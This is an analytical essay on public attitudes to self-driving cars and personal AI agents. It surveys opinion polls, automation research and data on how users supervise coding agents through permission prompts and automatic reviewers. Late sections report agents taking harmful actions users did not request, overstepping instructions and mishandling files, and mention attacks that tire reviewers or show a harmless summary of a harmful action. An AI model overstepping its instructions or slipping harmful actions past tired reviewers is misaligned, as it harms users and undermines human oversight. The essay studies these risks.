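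The 42 percent is best read as an upper limit on refusal for reasons other than safety. About a third of respondents never use taxis or ride services, so some of them were refusing taxis in general. Others may have been unable to imagine a perfectly safe car and answered about existing ones. But people do have objections that even a perfect safety record would not remove. When YouGov asked about the disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59 percent chose job losses for drivers, as many as chose technical malfunctions, and 49 percent chose the lack of human assistance.

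People can also object in advance to a harm that is very unlikely. Shariff and colleagues describe research by Koehler and Gershoff on *betrayal aversion*, a particular dislike of harm from something meant to protect. Participants preferred a vaccine that failed 2 percent of the time to one that failed 1 percent of the time but had a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm itself, even though the second was nearly twice as safe. A passenger with the same attitude might prefer a human driver who crashes more often to a self-driving car sold as safe that occasionally kills someone.

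These polls can't distinguish people who don't know about the IIHS results from people who don't believe them. Researchers could do so by showing the results to a random half of a sample, asking that half whether they believe them, and then offering everyone in the sample a free ride in a self-driving car.

Some people are willing to use driverless cars without believing they are safer. In the YouGov poll, 36 percent had ridden in one or would like to, about five times the share who thought a driverless car was safer than an average driver. Respondents named practical advantages of driverless taxis more often than safety. Forty-five percent liked not having to tip, and 17 percent expected fewer accidents.

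### Where software agents differ

A driverless car can kill its passenger or a stranger, so people have good reason to demand more of it than of software that books hotels. Trust in self-driving cars also depends on the stakes. In J.D. Power's 2026 survey, 54 percent had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, and 31 percent to transport children. Pedestrians face the risk without having agreed to it, and 61 percent of Americans told YouGov that a car with an average driver was safer to meet at a crosswalk than a self-driving one. When an agent books the wrong hotel, the loss falls mostly on the user, who may get the money back. Polls about cars therefore probably overstate how much users of such an agent would worry about physical safety or the risk to strangers.

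Attitudes to self-driving cars are likely to understate worries about giving AI agents private information. More Americans thought a driverless taxi offered more privacy than a taxi with a driver (26 percent) than thought it offered less (15 percent), presumably because no stranger is listening. An agent that reads someone's inbox, by contrast, has access to their private messages. Cars with cameras can also raise privacy concerns. In a June 2026 survey for the Greater London Authority, only 17 percent of Londoners trusted the companies behind autonomous passenger vehicles to collect and analyse personal data.

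The car also has a much clearer task than the agent. If Ruth gives an address and arrives there safely, the ride has succeeded, though she might dispute the route. If she asks her agent for "somewhere quiet near the client", it has to guess how much more she would pay and how much farther she would walk for quiet. A low accident rate therefore covers most of what a passenger wants from a car, but an agent can have a low error rate and still miss much of what Ruth wants.

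AI agents have no safety record comparable to that of self-driving cars. US regulators require companies to report self-driving car crashes, and police and insurance records provide a human baseline. Even with these records, IIHS had to clean the data by hand. Nobody keeps national statistics on how often human assistants book the wrong week or send a tactless email, so a developer who claimed that its agent made 68 percent fewer mistakes than a person would first have to measure how often people make them.

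Overall, people seem about as comfortable with AI agents as with self-driving cars. GWI's *Autonomous vehicles* reports that, in 2025, 26 percent of people who had heard of AI agents were comfortable with one taking an action for them, close to the 25 percent of Americans who would be comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car. The match may be a coincidence, since the surveys differ in their samples and questions. Someone who refuses a driverless taxi for fear of a crash could also be happy to let an agent book a taxi with a human driver.

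## Objections that remain when AI performs better than people

To test objections to various kinds of AI, researchers ask people about the technology as it is, then tell them to suppose that it outperforms humans and see how much opposition is left. Asking Americans whether they would ride in a perfectly safe robotaxi is a simple version of this test. A *performance-based objection* should fade as the system gets better or cheaper, while a *principle-based* one holds however well it performs.

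If Ruth, the architect, won't let an agent pay her suppliers because it might pay the wrong one, she is objecting to its performance. If she thinks a machine shouldn't write condolence letters at all, she is objecting on principle, and a better letter won't change her mind. She can also have both objections to the same task. Improving the agent would then remove only the performance objection and she would still refuse, so the test can miss worries about performance among people who also object on principle.

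### Which jobs people would automate

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School applied the test across the American labour market in *Performance or Principle* (2025). They surveyed 2,357 US adults, each of whom rated ten occupations drawn at random from a list of 940. According to *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), participants read an official job title and description, then said whether AI with its current capabilities should help workers with the job's core tasks, and whether it should take over those tasks completely. They then answered again, imagining AI that could do those tasks better than humans and for much less money.

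A majority supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with current AI and 58 percent with better and cheaper AI. Support for using AI to help human workers was 94 percent for current AI and almost 96 percent for advanced AI, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026).

The 30 and 58 percent are shares of occupations, not of people. Each occupation had only about 25 raters, so it would gain a majority if support for automation rose from 12 to 13 but not if it rose from 2 to 12. Support among people may therefore have grown by much more or much less than the near-doubling suggests. The same participants also answered both versions of the question, and some may have guessed that they were expected to change their answer. The imagined AI was both better and cheaper, so the results don't show which advantage persuaded people.

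Friis and Riley measured objections of principle separately. Participants rated their agreement with seven statements, including that machines should never do the job, however good AI gets. The researchers averaged the answers into scores from 1 to 7, and *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists ten of them.

| Strong objection | Score | Weak objection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
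| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Switchboard operators, including answering services | 2.52 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | File clerks | 2.17 |

An occupation counted as off-limits if its average score was reliably above 4, the midpoint of the scale. About 12 percent of occupations met this threshold. Together with the answers about automation, these results give a rough division of the labour market.

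| Public view of automating the occupation | Share of occupations |
|---|---|
| Majority support with current AI | 30% |
| Majority support only if AI is better and cheaper | 28% |
| No majority even then, but not off-limits | About 30% |
| Off-limits on principle | 12% |

The third row is based on the assumption that none of the off-limits occupations had majority support. According to SUFE Academic Newsletter, the jobs that technical progress alone would not open to automation include bakers, nuclear reactor operators and sports medicine physicians. The reasons are unclear. Some participants may have objected mildly on principle, and others may have worried about unemployment or doubted that AI could ever run a reactor safely.

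Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance to AI depends on how capable people think it is, but their own figures on majority support don't quite support that. At first, 70 percent of occupations lacked majority support, and only two-fifths of those gained it when the AI became better and cheaper. The conclusion is more convincing as a claim about outright moral prohibition, which was rare.

Even the 12 percent partly reflects the size of the survey. Suppose the scores for one occupation have a standard deviation of 1.8, which is a guess. With 25 raters, the margin of error for the average is about

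1.96 × 1.8 / √25 ≈ 0.7,

so an occupation has to average more than 4.7 to count as off-limits. With 100 raters, 4.4 would be enough. A larger survey would probably have put more occupations off-limits without anyone's opinion being different.

In many of the off-limits jobs, the human being is part of what people want. A robot that ran 100 metres in five seconds would outperform every sprinter, but spectators come to see what a person can do. Something similar may be true of a priest at a deathbed. The objection to AI judges is different, because judges have power over people who can't choose someone else. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* gives school psychologists and fraud examiners as examples of jobs that AI may be able to do but the public doesn't want it to do. For cashiers and conveyor operators, the public would accept AI doing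 more of the work than it can do now.

The jobs people want to protect also tend to be better paid and to employ a disproportionate share of White and female workers. Friis and Riley warn that the public's objections could therefore reinforce economic and racial inequality, though they might reduce gender inequality.

### Moral and medical decisions

Earlier experiments on single decisions tried to separate objections to a machine's performance from objections in principle. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies about driving, law, medicine and war. Participants were averse to machines making moral decisions in all four areas, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. The aversion persisted even when the outcome was good. Limiting the machine to advice, or making it seem more expert or more capable of feeling,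 showed some promise, but nothing removed the aversion easily.

A good record is more reassuring than a single good outcome, which may be luck. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) describes a study in which students were given such a record and could sign up for a free stress assessment. Some were told that a doctor would do it and others that a computer would, and both groups read that the provider had been right in 82 to 85 percent of past cases. Forty percent of those offered the doctor signed up, compared with 26 percent of those offered the computer.

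Longoni and colleagues traced this resistance to *uniqueness neglect*, a worry that AI will overlook what is unusual about one's own case. The resistance disappeared when the researchers presented the AI's care as personalized, or when the AI only supported a human doctor, so it probably isn't the objection of principle it appears to be.

A patient can accept an average accuracy figure and still expect a worse result for herself. Suppose a system is right in 90 percent of ordinary cases and 40 percent of unusual ones, and nine cases in ten are ordinary. Its overall accuracy is

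0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85.

Someone who believes her case is unusual should expect 40 percent rather than 85 percent. If unusual cases are rare, most people who believe this must be wrong, but their objection is still about performance. Ruth could doubt an agent with an excellent record on other people's trips for the same reason.

When people are told that a human and an algorithm perform equally well, their preference for the human can be small. Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI Taking Search Marketers’ Jobs* describes an experiment by Elisabeth Paulson and Kirk Bansak in which 9,000 people chose whether a human or an algorithm should decide on a loan application or a defendant's pretrial release. At equal performance, participants preferred the human by 4.3 percentage points for the loan and 7.6 for the pretrial release.

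People in that experiment tended to choose whichever they believed was better at the job. Of those who thought algorithms performed better, 56 percent chose the algorithm to decide on the defendant's release, while 63 percent of those who thought humans performed better chose the human. Search Engine Journal takes this to mean that the preference for humans isn't a fixed moral stance. That is a reasonable reading, but the preference may also shape the belief, since someone who hates the idea of a machine sending people to jail may rate its accuracy lower for that reason.

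People sometimes prefer an algorithm to a human for decisions about fairness. In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022), laboratory participants chose who would redistribute money among them, and more than 60 percent preferred an algorithm. Yet participants regarded the decisions made by humans more favourably.

It also matters whether the AI has to make a moral judgement or only apply one. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) found across five studies that people rated AI more positively than humans at upholding rules somebody else had set. Participants thought that AI, unlike a human, would have no ulterior motives. If Ruth has a rule against accepting gifts from building suppliers, she may be happy for an agent to turn them down. But the participants' reason for preferring AI is weaker if the agent's maker earns commissions.

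### Opposition to AI in general

Some people object to AI whatever the task. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by de Mello and colleagues, examines how much of this opposition is moral. The first of the four studies in the final version measured moral language in news headlines. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, who says that 69,890 headlines from 2018 to 2024 moralized AI about as much as genetically modified organisms and vaccines. Moralization rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Headlines show how journalists write about AI, which may differ from how their readers feel about it.

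The surveys are better evidence of public opinion. They asked representative samples of Americans about AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Most opponents said they would not change their minds even if AI proved safe and beneficial. At least by their own account, these opponents had what Friis and Riley would call an objection of principle.

However, only a minority of participants opposed AI outright, between 6 and 44 percent depending on the application. If just over half of these opponents could not be swayed in each case, they would make up between 3 and 22 percent of all participants. In an early version of the paper, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal AI, but apparently not for chatbots, the closest of the four applications to a personal agent.

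People who opposed one use of AI tended so strongly to oppose the others that a single underlying attitude best explained their answers. The researcher quoted by Marginal Revolution concludes that people who offer one practical reason after another are often expressing a feeling. That is surely true of some, but a single attitude can also rest on a single argument. An illustrator may oppose every use of AI because she thinks its developers took artists' work without permission, and proof that AI is useful doesn't address that objection. Many people likewise oppose the sale of human organs while understanding that it might shorten waiting lists.

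These attitudes also predicted behaviour. In the last study, participants from the earlier surveys did a grading task in which they could use AI. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used it 42 percent less often, even when it would have benefited them.

The researchers measured some of these attitudes up to 573 days before the task, so the opposition was more than a passing mood. It may not fully explain the lower use, though, because people who moralize AI may also have less practice with it, which would lower their use even without a moral objection.

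### Doubts about the test

Participants may not believe that an AI is as accurate as researchers ask them to imagine. For example, someone whose chatbot recently invented a restaurant might agree to imagine a flawless AI but still reject it because she expects similar mistakes. Researchers could then misread her answer as an objection on principle. They could check for this by asking participants afterwards how many mistakes they had pictured the AI making.

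Participants may also disagree with the researchers about what good performance is. Friis and Riley described an advanced AI that outperformed humans in the "core tasks" of each job. If someone thinks that caring about a child is a core task of childcare and that a machine can't care, this description makes no sense to her. Polling can't settle whether her objection is about performance or principle, because that depends on how one describes the job.

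In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) registered a stricter version of the test in May. They planned to ask about 1,500 Americans to compare human decisions with either autonomous weapons or AI judges. The AI starts out exactly as good as the human system. Its stated advantage then rises in steps from 1 to 30 percent and, for those who still refuse, up to 100 percent. People who refuse at every step are "never-switchers". This method would measure how much better AI has to be before each person accepts it, whereas Friis and Riley compared only two levels of performance. But some never-switchers may refuse because they don't believe the stated numbers.

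The researchers also try to test whether participants mean what they say by letting them raise or lower a $100 donation to an organization that opposes AI in the field they read about. Doubling the donation costs a participant a 75-cent bonus, but the researchers will carry out the choice of only one participant, picked at random. With 1,500 participants, the expected cost of doubling the donation is a twentieth of a cent, so the choice is little more binding than an ordinary survey answer.

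Answers about hypothetical AI can overstate or understate people's reluctance. People who refuse an imaginary AI may use a real one when it saves them time. But Riley told Harvard's magazine, in the article that SUFE Academic Newsletter reprints, that people may be less comfortable with automation "when it actually starts happening". His survey also didn't ask participants about their own jobs, where many would have the most to lose. The student sign-ups and the grading task show that reluctance can affect real choices, but neither involved handing an account to an agent.

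The order of questions can change how people judge AI. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Participants estimated how likely they would be to face discrimination from an AI system and from human recruiters when applying for a public-sector job. Half considered the AI first, and half considered the recruiters first. Those who started with the recruiters were less worried about AI, and those who started with AI were more worried about the recruiters.

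Part of the increase from 30 to 58 percent in the jobs survey could come from the same effect. The first question mentioned only AI's current capabilities, while the second compared AI with human workers. That comparison might have led some people to consider for the first time how often human clerks lose files. Researchers could test this by asking another group to think about human mistakes without imagining a better AI.

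The Exeter experiment does not show that principles are as easy to shift as expectations. Expecting discrimination is a prediction about performance, and a person can revise it while still believing that humans should make hiring decisions. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, warns in the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* that reminders of human bias can make an AI system look better even if it is still biased. A company could similarly try to gain customers' trust in its agent by reminding them how often they book the wrong date themselves, without improving the agent.

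### Booking travel and answering messages

The most useful evidence about personal agents comes from research on which uses of AI people find acceptable. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses, from ordering groceries to launching nuclear weapons, with each person considering 12. For each use, participants marked whether it was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or a threat to accountability, then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral.

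These five qualities predicted 91 percent of the variation in average acceptability between uses, compared with 70 percent for risk and benefit alone. People who dislike a use may tick every bad quality, which would inflate the first figure. To allow for this, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The five qualities then predicted 47 percent, which is still substantial.

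For the 40 personal uses, they estimated that

acceptability ≈ 3.90 − 1.04*R* + 2.72*B* − 1.16*D* − 1.59*U* − 0.11*A*,

where *R* is the share of people who consider the use risky, *B* the share who see a benefit, *D* the share who consider it dishonest, *U* the share who consider it unnatural, and *A* the share who think it reduces accountability. For automatic replies to social invitations and messages, these shares are 0.21, 0.56, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.31. The formula gives 4.45, close to the actual average of 4.43.

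It can also give a rough idea of the effect of better performance. The third column below shows the expected rise in acceptability if nobody considered the use risky, and the fourth shows the expected rise if nobody considered it dishonest or unnatural.

| What the AI does for the user | Acceptability | Gain without risk | Gain without dishonesty or unnaturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places automatic grocery orders | 5.74 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
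| Monitors health and schedules medical appointments | 4.94 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Replies to social invitations and messages | 4.43 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Manages personal finances | 4.25 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Makes financial decisions alone, including buying and selling stocks | 4.00 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

People's doubts about letting AI handle money are mostly about its performance, so a safer agent should overcome many of them. By contrast, few people consider automatic replies risky, but more than a quarter consider them dishonest.

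These gains are only illustrations, because the formula describes differences between uses, and making one use safer might not raise its acceptability by the same amount. Better agents would probably also seem more beneficial, which could matter more than the reduction in risk. If the share of people who saw a benefit in automatic replies rose from 56 to 80 percent, the formula would add another 0.65 points. Even so, the difference between money and messages is large enough to take seriously.

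The 100 uses did not include booking a flight. Planning social events, which is fairly similar, scored 5.67, with 3 percent calling it dishonest and 9 percent unnatural. Few people would probably think it wrong for an agent to buy a plane ticket. They may still want to choose the flight because they enjoy deciding, but that is a preference about their own role and doesn't imply that the agent is doing anything immoral.

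The findings about jobs apply only loosely to such errands. Friis and Riley asked about replacing paid workers, which a participant could oppose purely because people would lose their jobs. An agent that books Ruth's trips mostly does work she would otherwise do herself. She might feel differently about the agent if she had an assistant who booked her trips.

Ratings of whole occupations are also too broad, because people can find one part of a job meaningful and another pointless. For this reason, Ghia and Cerquitelli (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, had 202 workers rate 171 separate workplace tasks. Ruth could strongly object to an AI architect and still be happy to hand over her expense claims. Her agent's work is closer to that of file clerks and answering services, which had low scores, than to that of architects.

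Downes and colleagues found similar distinctions when they asked academics and communications professionals what they did and didn't use AI for. One academic would let AI supply the key points for a lecture but not write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". Another used AI to learn software but not to write, because sending people AI-written text felt dishonest. His objection applies directly to an agent that answers email, but asking whether AI should replace academics would not have revealed it.

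Answering email can also involve the kind of moral decision that Bigman and Gray studied. If Ruth oversleeps and misses a call, her agent has to choose whether to tell the client the truth, invent an excuse or give no reason. If two meetings clash, it has to decide whose time matters more. Most messages will require no such decision, and Ruth could make some of these decisions in advance with a rule such as "never give a false reason". An agent that applied her rule would be in the role where people rate AI above humans.

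The objection about honesty could become stronger as agents improve. Ruth's friends can easily recognize a clumsy automatic reply and discount it. If the agent imitates her perfectly, they will believe she wrote the reply herself.

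## How experience and safeguards change the supervision people want

Few people who answer polls about AI agents have used one for long. Programmers are the main exception, because agents that write and run code spread before agents that book travel. Programmers' habits show how people supervise an agent after giving it hundreds of tasks, which may differ from what they would have told a pollster before they started using one.

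### Supervision in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asked for approval before each action, but users could switch to full auto-approve, which let it act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approve in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40 percent.

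Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Anthropic divided the work into turns, which start when Claude begins working and end when it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent.

Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every step can correct the agent at the next prompt and seldom needs to stop it, while someone who lets it run has to interrupt it to correct it. Ruth, the architect, might start by approving each search, seat and payment. A year later, she might let her agent plan the whole trip, check its progress occasionally, and stop it when it starts comparing hotels in the wrong part of Lisbon.

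The interruptions are only partial evidence that experienced users watch closely. In about a third, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than nine in ten turns run without interruption.

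Some supervision starts with the agent. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

People were less involved when the work was harder. When other companies used Anthropic's models, people had some part in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the gap is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of steps.

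These habits may not carry over to personal agents. The Claude Code figures come from one company's product, and most of its users write software, which they can test before release and restore if it breaks. Ruth can't test a reply to an irritated client. The most experienced users are also unusually keen. The auto-approve figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Anthropic says even the average Claude Code user now spends 20 hours a week with it.

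People who disliked the product had presumably left long before their 750th session, and this alone could explain the rise in auto-approval. Suppose a fifth of new users always auto-approve, the rest never do, and nobody ever changes. If the first group were 2.7 times as likely to stay for 750 sessions, their share among the remaining users would be

(0.2 × 2.7) / (0.2 × 2.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.40.

The rate would double without anyone becoming more trusting. Following the same people over time would show how much of the rise comes from changed habits.

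Newer figures, measured differently, also show that many users let agents act without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that 62 percent of users have switched the checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making *auto mode* the default on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions so the user doesn't have to. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor, a competing programming tool, now does much the same for new users. A rise in unsupervised use will now partly reflect the companies' choice of default, so it will be harder to read as a sign of trust.

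There is less evidence about consumers. Webster (2026), in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, reports that pressure and experience with AI predict who is ready to hand over control first. As with the programmers, people who like delegating may simply have gained experience sooner.

### Trust, habit or fatigue

A user who stops checking may have learned that the agent is reliable, may be approving actions out of habit, or may be too tired of prompts to read them. All three look the same in the company's approval records, but they should change under different conditions. Earned trust should fall when the agent makes a mistake and vary with the task. Habit should persist even if the agent gets worse. Fatigue should grow with the number of recent prompts and fade after a rest.

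There is some evidence that people supervise agents less once the agents have earned their trust. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57 percent were more willing to grant a request if they trusted the tool or its maker from experience or reputation. Still, 77 percent said they check requests more carefully when the tool asks to write, delete or gain wider system access. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times people stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Reducing supervision was reasonable if the agent had improved that much, but Anthropic's staff are not typical users, and Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

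The same survey found evidence of habit and fatigue. A third of the practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. The survey recommends that designers not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because an approval doesn't show whether the user is satisfied or just tired.

An experiment could test whether trust, fatigue or habit makes people careless by independently varying how often the agent asks and how many mistakes it makes. Some programmers would work with an agent that asked often and others with one that asked rarely, and half of each group would see it make several mistakes. If people became careless only with the reliable agent, that would point to trust. If they became careless with any agent that asked often, that would point to fatigue or habit.

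### Why frequent prompts lose their value

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. It gave an earlier figure of 93 percent in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Neither figure proves that users have stopped reading the prompts, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Testing whether users are reading requires including a request they should refuse.

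The best measurement so far of how often people refuse dangerous commands comes from Anthropic. Through a research vendor, it had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The automatic reviewer in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

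Anthropic presents this as evidence of fatigue, and the fall from 17 to 5 percent in the share of dangerous commands testers caught is consistent with that. But testers missed about five in six even early on, so most of the failure must have another cause. They may not have understood the commands, or they may already have had a habit of clicking "yes". Giving people fewer prompts would not by itself make them good reviewers.

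The testers also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. In addition, Anthropic published the results to support a change to its own product. A programmer responsible for a company's customer database would probably refuse more than the testers' 13.6 percent. Still, the automatic check caught far more than the testers did, at 89 percent. Only six testers refused a command that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught to just under 90 percent.

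Anthropic found a similar difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

The automatic check did worse when the danger was less obvious. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17 percent, or about nine. In most of the misses, it correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. If Ruth told her agent to "clean up" her inbox, a similar check might treat that as permission to delete ten years of mail. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

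The problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites Felt and colleagues, who found in 2012 that few phone users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested. It also cites Böhme and Köpsell, who found that people accept a consent request more or less automatically if it resembles familiar legal boilerplate.

Fatigue can lead people to turn off approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action.

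Attackers could also exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear users down with requests or show them a harmless summary of a harmful action.

The testers' results change the earlier estimate of what a prompt is worth to Ruth. That estimate assumed that a $200 error occurs in 2 percent of tasks, that the user catches nine errors in ten, and that reading each request takes 50 cents' worth of time.

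| Share of errors the user catches | Average saving per prompt |
|---|---|
| 90%, as assumed earlier | $3.60 |
| 17%, like testers early in a session | $0.68 |
| 5%, like testers after 50 prompts | $0.20 |

At 5 percent, reading the prompt costs more than it saves. Ruth would be better off with fewer prompts that she read properly.

Employers can keep reviewers alert in ways that private users can't. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, having them regularly work without AI, and making sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving the agent's work. Ruth is the reviewer, but she also wants the trip booked, so she has an incentive to approve what the agent does.

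People seem to take some approvals more seriously than others. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for individual actions. A rejected plan may only mean that the user wanted something different, and most people in the experiment by He and colleagues trusted faulty plans. Still, the difference in rejection rates suggests that people engage more with decisions about the direction of the work than with repeated requests to run commands.

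### What people accept after discussion

Approval was also prominent when the public discussed agents at length. In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online forum with Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and three other companies for 503 people from the United States and India. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the method, called Deliberative Polling. Participants, chosen to represent the two countries, receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups and put questions to experts. The aim is to learn what people think after they have had time to consider a subject, which matters for a technology many have never used.

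Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. In discussion, they became open to these riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or left them in control, for example by requiring their approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

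The summaries don't give percentages from before and after the discussions, so they show the direction of participants' views but not how many people changed their minds. They also mention privacy and control together, but the people who would let an agent handle their medical records if it kept them private may not be the people who want a final veto. Stanford has announced a 2026 forum with more companies and a wider range of topics.

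In an earlier Stanford deliberation, participants became less likely to agree that more proactive agents are intrusive after discussing the subject, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. In several countries, many more people saw benefits in AI afterwards. Participants had weighed listed drawbacks as well as benefits, so the change wasn't simply a response to advertising. But discussion can make people more comfortable with a product without giving them any experience of its mistakes.

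The forum's participants wanted final approval over a kind of action that is rare and important, which gives approval its best chance of working. If companies instead ask users to approve every action, they will technically meet that demand but lose most of the benefit of approval.

### A small amount of control

People may be content with much less control than a veto. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to forecast students' scores on a standardized test. Participants could base their pay on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. In one study, fewer than half chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. About 70 percent chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, and almost as many chose it when the limit was 2 points.

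Adjusting a forecast by 2 points could have reduced the average error from 17.5 to 15.5 at best, so the participants gained very little influence over the result. Those who could adjust the forecasts still earned more, mainly because more of them used the model, which forecast better than they did. They were also more satisfied with the process and more willing to use the model later.

Being able to make small adjustments might also make people more willing to use agents. Ruth might be more willing to let an agent arrange her travel if she could change the seat or the last line of an email, even if she almost never did. However, the forecasts affected nobody else and participants could change them before they counted, whereas an agent may act while Ruth is asleep and unable to step in.

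The same effect could also mislead people. In the experiments, a nearly symbolic adjustment led participants to rely on a model that performed better than they did. It might also have led them to rely on one that performed worse, and lose money. A company could win users' trust by adding a few sliders to an error-prone agent, even if the sliders prevented no mistakes.

### What each safeguard does

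Safeguards for personal agents address different kinds of discomfort, and each has a cost.

| Safeguard | Discomfort it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | The agent choosing words or options the user wouldn't have chosen | Reading time |
| Approval for irreversible actions | Permanent harm | Waiting until the user answers |
| Spending limit | Large financial losses | Extra requests for legitimate expensive purchases |
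| Undo | Mistakes and second thoughts | Delays, backups and dearer bookings |
| Activity log | Not knowing what the agent did | Reading time and another store of private data |
| Refund | Paying for the agent's mistakes | Higher prices and disputes over claims |

A *preview* lets Ruth read the email before the agent sends it, as many of the OpenClaw students wanted. This works well for an email because she can judge the text itself, but badly when she can't interpret what the agent shows her. In an example from the study of mishandled files, a prompt asked the user to approve a short, routine-looking installation command, and approving it would have allowed whatever code was in the file to run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain-language summary, a colour that shows how easily the user could reverse the action, and a button for editing it. If the user doesn't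 answer, the agent should wait.

Even a clear preview can fail to show harm that comes from several actions together. Suppose Ruth lets her agent share a project folder with a builder, and a week later lets it move a client's contract into that folder. Each request looks harmless on its own, but the builder can now read the contract. For Ruth to notice this, the second preview would have to show who can see the folder.

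*Approval for irreversible actions* would greatly reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its models are irreversible, so an agent that took 500 actions would ask for approval about four times. A personal agent like Ruth's would ask more often, because it sends emails and pays for things, while nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's data were software work.

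Asking people about fewer actions helps only if the system recognizes the dangerous ones, and somebody has to decide in advance which actions those are. Yan tested an AI classifier that sorted an agent's tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. When a rule forbade one kind of action, the classifier failed to stop 14 percent of the tools the rule covered and wrongly stopped 4 percent of the others.

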